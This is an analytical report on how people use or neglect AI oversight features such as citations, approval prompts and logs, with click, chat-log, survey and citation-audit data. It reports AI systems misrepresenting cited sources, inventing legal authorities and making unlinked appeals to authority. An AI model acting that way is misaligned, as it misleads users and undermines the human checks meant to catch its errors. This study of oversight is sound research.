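# Oversight affordances that overseers leave unused

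## What an oversight affordance is and how a check can fail

An oversight affordance is a feature of an AI system that makes it possible for a person to check, question or stop the system, whether or not anyone does. The most familiar example is the source links that come with a machine-written answer. Google puts such answers, called AI Overviews, at the top of many search results pages. A query about the year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame produced an AI Overview stating that there was no record of his induction. The answer linked to the Hall of Fame's own website, which lists Ma among 165 inductees. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), first published in The New York Times, reports the case.

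A reader who followed the link and looked down the list would have caught the error. How often readers do this is an empirical question, and it matters because companies and lawmakers both rely on people being able to check. Google asks users in its fine print to double-check AI Overviews. When two publishers sued the company in Munich over false statements in overviews, Google argued in part that users could verify the sources through the links. The court rejected this argument in June 2026, and Google said it would appeal the ruling (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that what such oversight should consist of usually goes unspecified.

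The overseer is the person meant to do the checking, who may be a casual chatbot user, a programmer, a doctor or an official with a legal duty. Five affordances are in wide use. Citations are links or references that let a reader compare a claim with its source. A reasoning display is text that the system presents as its step-by-step thinking, in full or in summary, so that a reader can look for a faulty step. A confidence score is a number or phrase for how likely an output is to be right. An approval prompt pauses an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running commands or sending messages) until a person permits or refuses its next action. An audit log records what a system did so that someone can examine it later.

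### What a thing offers and what signals the offer

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" from the verb "to afford". In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on visual perception, he used it to mean what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". An affordance is relative to whoever might act on it. A rigid surface at knee height is a seat, for example, but knee height differs between a child and an adult. An affordance also exists whether or not anyone currently needs it. A postbox affords the mailing of letters to a letter-writing human in a community with a postal system, even when nobody in the street has a letter to send.

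Whether overseers can use a check depends on their skills and access. A link to a Japanese journal article lets someone who reads Japanese and has a subscription check the source, but it is of little use to anyone else. An engineer with access rights can audit a log in raw machine format. The claim that users can check a system is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which users.

Donald Norman, who brought Gibson's word "affordance" into design in 1988, later complained about how designers used it. Norman (1999) pointed out in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)* that a user can click anywhere on a computer screen. The designer controls whether the user sees that clicking a particular spot would be useful. That is a perceived affordance, and on screens it rests mostly on learned conventions, such as the hand-shaped cursor over a link. In a 2008 column, *Signifiers, not affordances*,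 Norman called the cue a signifier, a term that covers any perceivable sign people can interpret. An empty railway platform is one, because a late passenger can infer from it that the train has gone.

*Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991) distinguishes hidden affordances, where an action is possible but nothing perceptible indicates it, from false affordances, where appearances suggest an action that is not available. An audit log that an administrator can reach only through an undocumented menu is a hidden affordance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives an example of a false one, in which an answer says "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday" but does not link to any notice. The sentence sounds sourced, but the reader has nothing to open. A false oversight affordance can do more damage than a missing one, because a reader may take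 the appearance of a source as a reason not to look further.

Gaver also observed that one affordance often reveals the next. For example, someone who grasps a door handle finds that it turns. Most oversight affordances are layered in this way. To check a cited sentence, a reader hovers over the small number after it to see a page title, clicks the title to open the page, and looks there for the relevant passage, and can give up at any of these steps.

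### From an available check to a corrected error

A check can correct an error only if it exists and the overseer notices it, opens it, gets from there to the relevant evidence, recognises that the evidence contradicts the output, and acts on that before the harm occurs. In the case of Ma's induction, everything up to the evidence was in place. For another query in the same article, the check failed at a later step. An AI Overview dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987, a year late, and offered three links: a Facebook page without the date, a travel blog that was inexact, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. A reader could have opened all three and still been unsure of the year.

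Years before AI chatbots came into wide use, Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* described a similar sequence for computer security messages, in which a person notices a message, understands it, remembers it and applies it. Cranor warned that people may skip or repeat steps. Cranor also placed these messages on a scale from passive, which are easy to ignore, to active, which interrupt the user's task. A citation is near the passive end and an approval prompt is at the active end, so they tend to fail at different points. An overseer will notice a prompt that has stopped the work, but may look at it without taking in what it shows. The closest counterpart for AI is the list of preconditions that Gaube and colleagues give: the information is available, the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly, the overseer is able to act, and an intervention is feasible.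 Their list has no separate entry for the decision to open a check, although passive affordances need an entry for that step most.

The detection rate, the share of real errors that the overseer catches, is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the steps before it (the bar stands for "given"):

detection rate = P(exists) × P(noticed | exists) × P(opened | noticed) × P(evidence reached | opened) × P(error recognised | evidence reached)

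Multiplying once more, by the probability that the overseer acts in time on a recognised error, gives the share of errors corrected. Take 1,000 wrong answers, each with a source link, and some invented probabilities:

| Step | Invented probability | Errors still on course for correction |
|---|---|---|
| Check exists | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Overseer notices it | 0.8 | 800 |
| Overseer opens it | 0.1 | 80 |
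| Overseer reaches the relevant evidence | 0.5 | 40 |
| Overseer recognises the error | 0.6 | 24 |
| Overseer acts in time | 0.9 | 21.6 |

About 22 errors in 1,000 get corrected. The use rate, the share of occasions on which someone carries out the available check, is 8 percent in this example (0.8 × 0.1). If training or clearer sources made recognition perfect, the number of corrected errors would rise from 22 to 36. If instead everyone who noticed the link opened it, and nothing else changed, the number would rise to 216. Repairing a single step can multiply the number of corrected errors by at most one divided by that step's present probability, which is a factor of ten for opening and less than two for recognition.

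But "nothing else changed" is a large assumption. The few people who open links today may do so because they already suspect an error or know the subject, and the rest might recognise fewer errors on the same page. People could also pay less attention if they were forced to open links. If everyone who noticed a link had to open it and recognition fell from 0.6 to 0.06 as a result, the number of corrected errors would be back at 22. For the same reason, it is risky to multiply rates from separate studies, such as a click rate from web searchers and a recognition rate from students in a laboratory, because the result doesn't describe either group.

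### Kinds of failure

Disuse means never performing an available check, such as opening a cited source. It includes both readers who didn't see the link and readers who saw it but didn't open it, though a more visible link would help only those who didn't see it.

In perfunctory use, the overseer completes a check without examining anything, for instance by approving a prompt without reading it. Any log will still show a completed check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, describes users who keep prompting and approving while paying attention only to whether the agent has finished or the application runs. Automation bias and approval fatigue both contribute to this behaviour. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Approval fatigue is declining attention to approval prompts as they accumulate, and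 is closely related to the habituation that *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* attributes to the overuse of security messages. More information does not always help, because explanations that users find hard to follow can make automation bias worse, according to earlier research that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reviews.

An overseer may also use the check competently, reading with care, and still miss the error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes people who reviewed a long trace of an agent's steps and overlooked small errors with large effects. Urging them to check more would achieve little, because they did check. The evidence may have been too long or too far from their expertise, or the trace may have left the mistake out.

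Sometimes the overseer sees the error but cannot do anything about it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) names four conditions that an effective overseer must meet: causal power (an available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (the person knows the risk exists and what would avert it), self-control (the person can carry out the action) and fitting intentions (the person wants to avert the risk). A benefits clerk who knows that a recommendation is wrong but has no permission to change it has epistemic access without causal power. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it creates an illusion of control.

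Finally, some checks are not worth making. Suppose that a check takes two minutes, that one answer in fifty is wrong and that the check exposes half of the wrong ones. Catching each error then takes 200 minutes of checking, which may be worthwhile for a tax return but not for film trivia. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* reasoned along these lines, accepting low-stakes outputs readily and refusing to use others directly. On a single occasion, selective checking looks the same as neglect, but over many occasions a selective overseer checks more as the stakes and the chance of error go up. However, someone who checks only what looks doubtful will miss the errors that look fine, and fluent machine-written text contains many of them.

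### Running the code, and knowing the answer

The distinctions are harder to apply when the overseer ignores the affordance and checks in some other way. For example, a programmer asks an AI agent for a script that adds up a year's invoices. The agent offers a line-by-line view of the code, but the programmer skips it, runs the script, gets a plausible total and moves on.

The programmer did not use the code view, but running the script could still reveal some errors. A crash or a total of zero would have been obvious, but a script that silently dropped every invoice with a missing date would have run without errors. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which concerns research results that AI systems produce, distinguishes the claim that someone makes, the artefact that a tool runs and the verdict that the tool returns. A validated tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact,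 but no tool can confirm that the artefact matches the claim. In this case, it is true that the script ran without errors, but that doesn't show whether it adds up all the invoices.

Unit tests, small programs that check whether code gives the expected result on chosen inputs, catch some of the errors that running the code misses, but not all. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cautions that such proxies may not suit the task or the user's expertise, and proposes that an agent supply a short summary of, for example, how it handled missing values. That summary would expose the dropped invoices if it was accurate and somebody read it. Adding up one month by hand and comparing the totals would also expose them. Running the code therefore checks only for errors that would change what the programmer sees, so the same run can be competent use of the check for one bug and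 perfunctory use for another.

Click counts can also mislead when an expert already knows the answer. A pharmacist reads an AI system's statement of the maximum daily dose of a common drug, sees that it is right and leaves the citation alone. A click count records this as disuse, though opening the source would have added almost nothing. The chain covers only errors detected through the affordance, but an expert can also detect errors from memory. If an expert recognises a share *k* of errors unaided and catches a share *D* of the remainder by using the affordance, the total share caught is *k* + (1 − *k*) × *D*. With an invented *k* of 0.7 and the table's value of 0.024 for *D*, the expert catches about 71 percent of errors while opening no more links than anyone else.

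This is a good reason not to read a low use rate as a low detection rate, but it justifies skipping a check less often than experts may think. A pharmacist whose knowledge is out of date may confidently reject a correct dose. Knowing that a claim is true also doesn't verify its citation, so a lawyer can be right about the law and still cite a judgment that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case that Biswas and Lin mention, a federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted fictitious authorities from an AI system.

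### What each measure can show

In a 1999 essay, Norman urges designers to watch people in their normal environment instead of speculating about what they do. With AI systems, software does much of the watching, and each thing it can count is evidence about only part of the chain.

Clicks show that someone opened a source, but not why or whether they read it, and they don't capture checks made elsewhere. Conversation transcripts contain even less evidence of checking. Biswas and Lin classified 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies, but their data include neither clicks on sources nor independent browsing. A user who looked something up, found it correct and carried on would therefore count as having accepted the answer without a visible check. A user who visibly challenges an answer may still be wrong.

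Hovering, or resting the pointer on a link, is weak evidence that someone noticed the link, because pointers drift and touchscreens usually have no pointer. When hovering opens a preview that shows the relevant sentence, the hover can also be the entire check, so counting clicks would undercount checks. Eye tracking is more direct. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study which found that most people never looked for the lock icon that marks a secure web page.

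The time an overseer spends on an approval prompt is more useful for showing that they didn't check the command than for showing that they did. Nobody can read a forty-line command in one second, so an approval that fast is perfunctory. An overseer who takes four minutes might have read the command closely or might have been on the phone.

Self-reports can capture checks that logs miss. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) sorted students' descriptions of how they verify AI answers. Its categories include comparing answers with classmates, which no chatbot records, and checking only when an answer seems off. The wording of the question matters. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) treats trust and verification as separate processes, so a survey question about how much people trust a chatbot does not measure whether they check it. People may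 also overstate how much they check because checking reflects well on them, and they cannot report lapses they never noticed. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* deliberately handed over evaluation in some situations and failed to notice inadequate oversight in others.

The override rate is the share of machine recommendations that a human reviewer changes or rejects. Organisations can compute it from records they already hold, but it is easy to misread. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer changes 50, the override rate is 5 percent whether the reviewer found every error or picked 50 recommendations at random. The random picks would catch two or three errors and spoil about 47 good recommendations. A falling rate is also ambiguous, because the machine may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped looking.

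A seeded error test removes that ambiguity by planting errors whose number and location the tester knows. *To Err Is Human* (2025) provides an example, although the checker it tested was an AI system that looks for mistakes in published papers. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes the system flagged, a precision of 83.2 percent. Precision doesn't count missed mistakes, so the researchers also inserted 90 of their own, and the system found 60 percent of them. It did better on formulas (66.7 percent) than on cross-references (53.8 percent), so a different mix of planted errors would have produced a different score.

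With human overseers, the setting matters too. People who know they are being tested may look harder than usual, but *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* notes that people also expose themselves to more risk in a laboratory than in daily life. Planting errors in ordinary work avoids much of this, provided that someone removes them before they do harm. The score on a seeded test doesn't show why an error was missed, so the test is most useful alongside the cruder measures. If the overseer missed the error and never clicked on the source, that suggests disuse, or an expert whose memory was wrong. If they approved the work after one second, the miss suggests perfunctory use. If they spent four minutes in the right document and still missed the error, the document or the overseer's training needs attention, and more reminders to check would not help.

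## How often people question what an AI tells them

The broadest evidence on how often people check a chatbot's answers comes from large collections of real conversations, which show what people type after reading an answer. Anyone can ask for a source or tell the chatbot it is wrong, whatever features the interface has. Most replies in these records do not question the answer, although nearly everyone surveyed says they verify answers at least sometimes.

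### Replies in chat logs

Biswas and Lin used two collections of chatbot conversations. ShareChat holds conversations that users of several chatbots made public, and WildChat holds ChatGPT conversations whose users opted in. They paired each answer with the user's next message and had a language model sort these replies. The model first set aside replies that did not engage with a checkable claim or recommendation, leaving 368,644 of the 489,283 pairs. It labelled a reply "checking" if the user asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), "challenging" if the user disputed the answer or proposed a correction, and "accepting" if the user carried on without doing either.

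Users checked or challenged the AI's answer in 28.7 percent of the qualifying replies (30.3 percent in ShareChat and 25.2 percent in WildChat). Biswas and Lin do not give the overall split between checks and challenges, but their turn-by-turn figures suggest that challenges are somewhat more common. After accepting one answer, users checked the next in 8.2 percent of cases and challenged it in 10.1 percent.

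The 28.7 percent doesn't measure how often people check facts. Asking "Are you sure?" sends the question back to the system that made the claim, and a challenge may have little to do with facts. The ratio of challenges to acceptances was about twice as high for answers that contained a refusal as for other answers, presumably because people object to being refused. The figure also leaves out answers that got no reply, including the last one in many conversations. Someone who stopped there may have looked the claim up or used it unchecked.

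The labels are uncertain because only one person reviewed a sample of them. That coder agreed with 89 percent of the "checking" labels, 92 percent of the "challenging" labels and 81 percent of the "accepting" labels. Errors in "accepting" matter most because about 71 percent of qualifying replies carry that label. If a fifth of those labels are wrong, about 14 percent of all qualifying replies are mislabeled as "accepting". The true rate of questioning would be close to 40 percent if all of those mislabeled replies were checks or challenges, and about 26 percent if none were. With only one coder, nobody knows how often two people would agree on whether a reply is checking or challenging.

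A minority of conversations contain much of the questioning. Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users in the top tenth of conversations questioned the chatbot in at least 70 percent of their replies. Chance alone would not produce this pattern, because if every reply in a five-reply conversation had the same 28.7 percent chance of questioning the answer, fewer than 3 percent of conversations would have four or more such replies.

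Checking one reply does little to make users check the next. Users were 13.6 percentage points more likely to check right after a check than right after an acceptance, but 10.8 points of that difference remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation. Most of the repetition therefore comes from differences between conversations. Some of these differences are related to the task: 14.0 percent of conversations that opened with a request for technical help were in the top tenth for checking, compared with 5.2 percent of those about writing. Because the analysis tracks conversations rather than people, it cannot show whether a few habitual sceptics do most of the questioning or whether ordinary users become sceptical when a task goes badly.

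In WildChat, users questioned 20.1 percent of the answers from one version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8 percent of those from GPT-4o, a later and more capable model. More questioning therefore does not mean a worse model. Perhaps users brought harder problems to GPT-4o, or had learned by then that chatbots make mistakes.

Users who wanted to check an answer often had no link to open, at least in the saved text. Phrases that invoke research, experts or reports appeared in 31.9 percent of the answers, but only 1.33 percent contained an explicit web address. The two were almost uncorrelated, so answers that appealed to an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address. Many of these appeals are therefore false affordances, apparent sources that the reader cannot open.

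The gap is probably narrower than 24 to 1. When the coder looked at about 20 of the flagged answers, only two thirds were actually appeals to outside authority, which would lower the ratio to about 16 to 1. The exported records also omit material that users may have seen. ChatGPT's and Gemini's exports lack the source fields that Perplexity's and Grok's have. Only 0.5 percent of Perplexity's records show explicit web addresses, even though it is a search service known for its cited answers.

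Users questioned an answer more when it included a web address. The ratio of checks to acceptances was 1.73 times as high for these answers as for those without one, after adjustment for topic, length, platform and other factors. The link may have given users something to ask about, or users who already had doubts may have asked for links.

### When the chatbot hands over finished work

Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, measured a wider set of habits in *The AI Fluency Index*. It had a Claude model record whether any of 11 behaviours appeared in each of 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. The behaviours included checking facts, questioning Claude's reasoning and pointing out missing context.

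Users questioned the AI's reasoning 5.6 times as often in conversations where they refined the work over several exchanges as in those where they accepted the first response. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* gives the difference as 14.7 percentage points. These figures imply rates of about 18 percent and 3 percent. Since 85.7 percent of the conversations involved refinement, users questioned the reasoning in about 16 percent of all conversations. The same calculation gives about 20 percent for pointing out missing context.

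Anthropic's figure is lower than Biswas and Lin's 28.7 percent, even though it covers whole conversations, which give a user several chances to question something, while theirs covers single replies. This is at least partly because Anthropic counted only requests for Claude to explain its rationale, while Biswas and Lin also counted corrections, disagreements and requests for confirmation. The choice of definition can evidently affect the result more than the choice of users does.

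In 12.3 percent of the conversations Claude produced an artefact, such as a piece of code, a document or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in these conversations. They were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. They also did less to evaluate what they got back:

| Behaviour | Change when Claude produced an artefact |
|---|---|
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 points |
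| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioning the reasoning | −3.1 points |

A drop of three points from a base of about 16 percent is a reduction of roughly a fifth. Questioning fell even though users were 9.7 points more likely to refine the work in these conversations, and refinement otherwise goes with more questioning.

Anthropic offers three explanations. Users may treat a polished result as finished because it looks finished. Factual precision may matter less in such tasks, for example when someone is designing an interface rather than writing a legal analysis. Or users may evaluate the work elsewhere, by showing the draft to a colleague or by running the code, as the programmer did with the invoice script.

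Only the first explanation implies that people were overseeing the work less well than they should. The classifier's only input was the chat, so it would give the same label to a user who tested a program for an hour and to one who never opened it. Comparing documents with code would help, because users can't test a document by running it. If questioning fell just as much for documents, testing outside the chat would be a less likely explanation. The sample is also limited to one week, leaves out brief exchanges and probably leans towards early adopters.

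### What people say they do

Surveys can capture checks that people make outside the chat. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey conducted before an experiment on confidence and source labels. In May 2025, the polling company YouGov questioned 1,000 US adults who used an AI system at least once a month. In that survey, 94.7 percent said they verified answers sometimes but not always, 3.9 percent said they never did, and 1.4 percent said they always did.

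The survey asked how often people took each of seven steps. The most common were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the AI provided and seeing what other people had said about the topic online. The list also included discussing the topic with a friend, and it was broad enough that few people could honestly answer "never" to every step.

On average, respondents agreed slightly with the statement "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" (3.41 on a five-point scale). They were nearly neutral (3.12) on the statement that they don't fact-check unless something seems obviously false. When they gave reasons for checking, 58.5 percent mentioned accuracy for their own purposes, 52.2 percent accuracy before sharing with others, and 38.9 percent an important or high-stakes subject.

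Eighty-one percent of respondents said they had come across false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days, and 95.4 percent were at least somewhat confident that they could judge accuracy. Neither figure is a good measure of how many errors they caught, because someone who never checks answers may sincerely report having seen no errors.

The largest workplace survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered people in 47 countries, including 32,352 employees, between November 2024 and January 2025. Among employees, 66 percent said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. This includes 24 percent who had done so "rarely" and 42 percent who had done so sometimes, often or very often.

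*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites 66 percent as the share of employees who rely on the output of language models "without verifying accuracy", which sounds like a habit. The original survey question was whether people had ever done this, so the 66 percent includes any employee who checks nearly everything but once pasted in a summary unread.

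The remaining 34 percent said that they had never relied on AI output without evaluating it, while only 1.4 percent in the YouGov survey said that they always verified it. The surveys had different samples and also asked about different behavior. Reading an answer and finding it sensible is a way of evaluating it, whereas Warren and colleagues asked about steps beyond reading the answer, such as a search or a conversation with an expert. Much of what employees call evaluation may therefore be reading with some care, which will catch an implausible claim but not a plausible false one.

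Gillespie and colleagues also asked how often employees engaged critically with AI, for instance by verifying output before using it or considering a tool's limitations. On average, about half did so most of the time or always. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to engage critically (53 percent against 40 percent), but also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63 percent against 46 percent). The gap in complacent or inappropriate use persisted after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. So careful and careless use can go together, as one would expect if people decide answer by answer whether to check.

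Gillespie and colleagues warn that respondents may have understated their lapses, even in an anonymous survey. Some surveys measure attitudes instead of behaviour. In a 2025 Microsoft workplace survey, 60 percent of employees said they were confident enough in AI output that they didn't need to check its accuracy, though some may still check before sending a figure to a client.

### How much "sometimes" can cover

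Suppose a person reads 60 AI answers in a month and has a 5 percent chance of checking each one, independently of the others. The chance of checking at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent, so almost everyone like this could truthfully say they sometimes verify, even though 19 in 20 answers would go unchecked. If the chance of checking each answer were 90 percent, the chance of checking all 60 would be 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2 percent, so the person would almost certainly also have to answer "sometimes". Real people vary more than this, and some hardly ever check, but a result like 94.7 percent saying they sometimes verify is compatible with almost any rate of checking.

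The surveys and the chat logs also record largely different acts. The three most common methods in the YouGov survey don't appear in a transcript unless the user comes back to report a problem. The step most visible in a transcript, asking the AI for a confidence rating, was among the least common in the survey. It would therefore be a mistake to add the two kinds of figures together or to treat either as an upper limit on the other. Finding out whether people open the sources they are given requires click data.

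People who question few answers may also be making a sensible choice about which ones to check. Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with false answers from ChatGPT, and 11 percent described adjusting their trust to the situation. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70 to 80 percent when the answer had to be correct.

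Someone might get 60 answers a month, six of them about health or money, and check only those six. Their use rate is 10 percent, and they have checked every answer with serious consequences. Someone who checks six answers at random has the same use rate and gives the same reply to a survey, but on average checks fewer than one of the six that matter.

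## Citations and whether readers open them

Each step in checking a claim against its cited source can expose a different fault. The reader first has to work out which claim the citation belongs to, since a single number at the end of a paragraph may cover one sentence or five. Opening the link shows whether the page exists, and skimming it shows whether it is on the right subject. To learn whether the page supports the claim, the reader has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Even if the passage does support the claim, the page may be unreliable.

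Opening the link is the easiest of these steps to count, so most of the evidence concerns it.

### Clicks in Google searches

The best data on ordinary readers come from the Pew Research Center, which recorded the web browsing of 900 consenting American adults throughout March 2025. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) repeated the panel's 68,879 Google searches in April and found that 18 percent produced an AI Overview. People had clicked on a source cited in the overview on about 1 percent of their visits to pages with an AI Overview.

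Readers rarely clicked the links even though, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 88 percent of the overviews cited three or more sources. At a click rate of 1 percent, the 12,593 searches with an overview yield only about 130 clicks, which is too few to show who clicks or what prompts them.

The figure could be somewhat too low or too high. Pew matched clicks only against the first three links in each overview, and the overviews it collected in April may have differed from the ones people saw in March. On a phone, Google might show no sources until the reader tapped "Show more". On the other hand, when the same link appeared in both the overview and the ordinary results, Pew counted the click as one on the overview.

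A newer experiment gives a rough ceiling on how often readers open citations. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 US Chrome users in January 2026 and recorded their activity for two weeks with a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95 percent of participants noticed no change or were unsure. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 among those for whom it was hidden. The difference is 38 percent, though the researchers later put it at 39.8 percent in an article for ProMarket.

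Agarwal and Sen counted all clicks from the page to outside sites and did not report clicks on cited sources separately. However, 72 percent of searches with a visible overview led to no outside click, so users clicked a cited source in at most 28 percent of these searches. The actual share is probably far lower, because the count also includes clicks on ordinary results.

The experiment also shows that overviews reduce a kind of checking that people used to do without intending to. In a traditional search, people usually have to open a page to get their answer, so they see the source. An overview at the top of the results page removes that need. When the overview appeared lower down, it made no difference to clicks.

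### Readers with a reason to check

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine chatbots, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and to judge the accuracy of each answer. Most people who search the web aren't trying to judge accuracy. Nobody told the students to look at the references. Of the nine chatbots, ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references (about 22 percent) and clicking on them (about 12 percent).

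A sample of twelve students is too small to show much about how often students in general open references. One student who opened every reference would produce a click rate of 8 percent even if the other eleven opened none, so a single person could account for two thirds of ChatGPT's rate. Even if none of the twelve had clicked, the share of students who sometimes do could be as high as 22 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The differences between chatbots are even weaker evidence. The study does suggest that asking people to judge accuracy is not enough to get them to open the sources, although these students had nothing at stake and may have felt that they already knew why leaves change colour.

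Researchers have more reason to look at sources, and there is much more data about them. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyses logs from Asta, a research assistant made by the Allen Institute for AI. One of its tools writes literature reports. Clicking a citation in a report opens a card with supporting excerpts from the paper and a link to the paper's page. Users followed at least one such link on 5.5 percent of reports that a language model had rated high quality and 3.8 percent of those it had rated low quality.

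These rates undercount checking, because a reader can compare the claim with the excerpt on the card without following the link. Users clicked the evidence 27 percent more often on their fourth query than on their first, so some seem to learn what the cards are for.

More troubling, the weaker reports attracted fewer clicks. If people opened papers mainly to catch errors, we would expect weaker reports to attract more. Haddad and colleagues use clicks as a sign of satisfaction, since people who clicked were more likely to return to the tool. Perhaps many people who click simply want to read the paper, in which case even a low click rate overstates how much checking goes on.

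### Checks that leave the citation unopened

People can also check an answer without opening its citations. Some, like the pharmacist, already know the subject, and others may search again or open a different result. Pew found that on pages with an overview, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits and ended their browsing session in 26 percent. In the remaining visits, roughly 65 percent, they searched Google again or went to some other site, and any of those visits might have been to check the answer.

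But people did these things about as often, roughly 69 percent of the time, on pages without an overview. If many readers were checking overviews by searching again, the share should be higher on pages with overviews, unless other differences between the two kinds of search hide the effect. The experiment avoids that problem because it randomly assigned who saw overviews. People who saw them opened fewer outside pages, but Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the groups in total searches or in clicks on Google's own tabs and suggested searches.

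People may also check sources in ways that leave no trace in a browser, such as asking a colleague. In Chapekis and colleagues' statistical model, a person one standard deviation above the average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking on a search result. A small group could therefore be opening sources regularly even though the overall rate is 1 percent. A later section discusses whether their checking protects everyone else.

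The other half of the objection is that many questions, like film trivia, aren't worth checking. This justifies low click rates in general only if readers can tell which answers are worth checking. They need some sign that an answer is doubtful, and citations themselves make doubtful answers harder to spot.

### The effect of an unopened citation

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant pages from a web search, while others got random pages that the researchers had collected for other people's questions. The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants could see a web address only by hovering over its number.

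Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants hovered over citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, just under 10 percent, and 42 percent of the participants who saw citations hovered over at least one. Counting a hover as checking is generous, because hovering revealed only an address.

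People put less trust in the answers they checked. Checking may not have caused this, since people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. But people also trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, and the two looked identical until someone hovered over a citation. That difference presumably came from participants who checked, some of whom may then have distrusted later answers too. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55 and answers with no citations averaged 7.73, a difference small enough to be chance. Random citations seem to have raised trust only when nobody checked them, although the number of checked answers is small.

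In a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults the text of real AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increase was the same when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid.

Li and Aral also found that people who trusted AI search more clicked more, which seems to contradict Ding and colleagues. The two results are compatible if some people open a source because they doubt the answer and others because they like it and want to read more. The Asta logs are consistent with this explanation.

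If citations make an answer more believable but hardly any readers open them, adding citations could lead readers to catch fewer errors. An answer without sources might prompt them to do a second search. Neither experiment tested this, because both measured trust rather than whether readers caught errors.

### What readers would find if they looked

Citations are not sound often enough to deserve this trust. Two large audits from 2026 found that they are often faulty, and that the faults tend to lie beyond the point where a hurried reader would stop.

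Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write research reports. They then tested whether each cited link worked, whether the page was about the same subject as the claim, and whether it supported the claim. The results for five of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
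| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4's links nearly always led to a working page on the right subject, but fewer than half of its citations supported their claims. A reader who checked only that the page opened and looked relevant would miss this. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 78.6 to 16.7 percent, while the links remained as valid and relevant as before. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80 to 57.9 percent.

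These scores are probably somewhat harsh. A language model judged the citations, and the researchers calibrated it against only 50 to 100 manually reviewed judgments. It counted uncertain cases as failures. A citation at the end of a passage also had to support every uncited sentence before it, which is a stricter standard than many human authors follow. A claim may still be true even if the cited page does not support it.

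In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 real questions from expert forums to ten models with web search and compared 761,495 citations with the cited pages. A language model again judged the results, and it agreed well with human annotators on samples of 200. In 30.6 percent of cases, the answer misrepresented the source, usually by attributing something to it that it did not contain. In 27.1 percent, the type of source was unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. Models that did better on one of these measures often did worse on the other. GPT-5 mostly chose suitable sources but misrepresented 42.3 percent of them, while Claude Haiku misrepresented only 12.3 percent but chose unsuitable ones 30.1 percent of the time.

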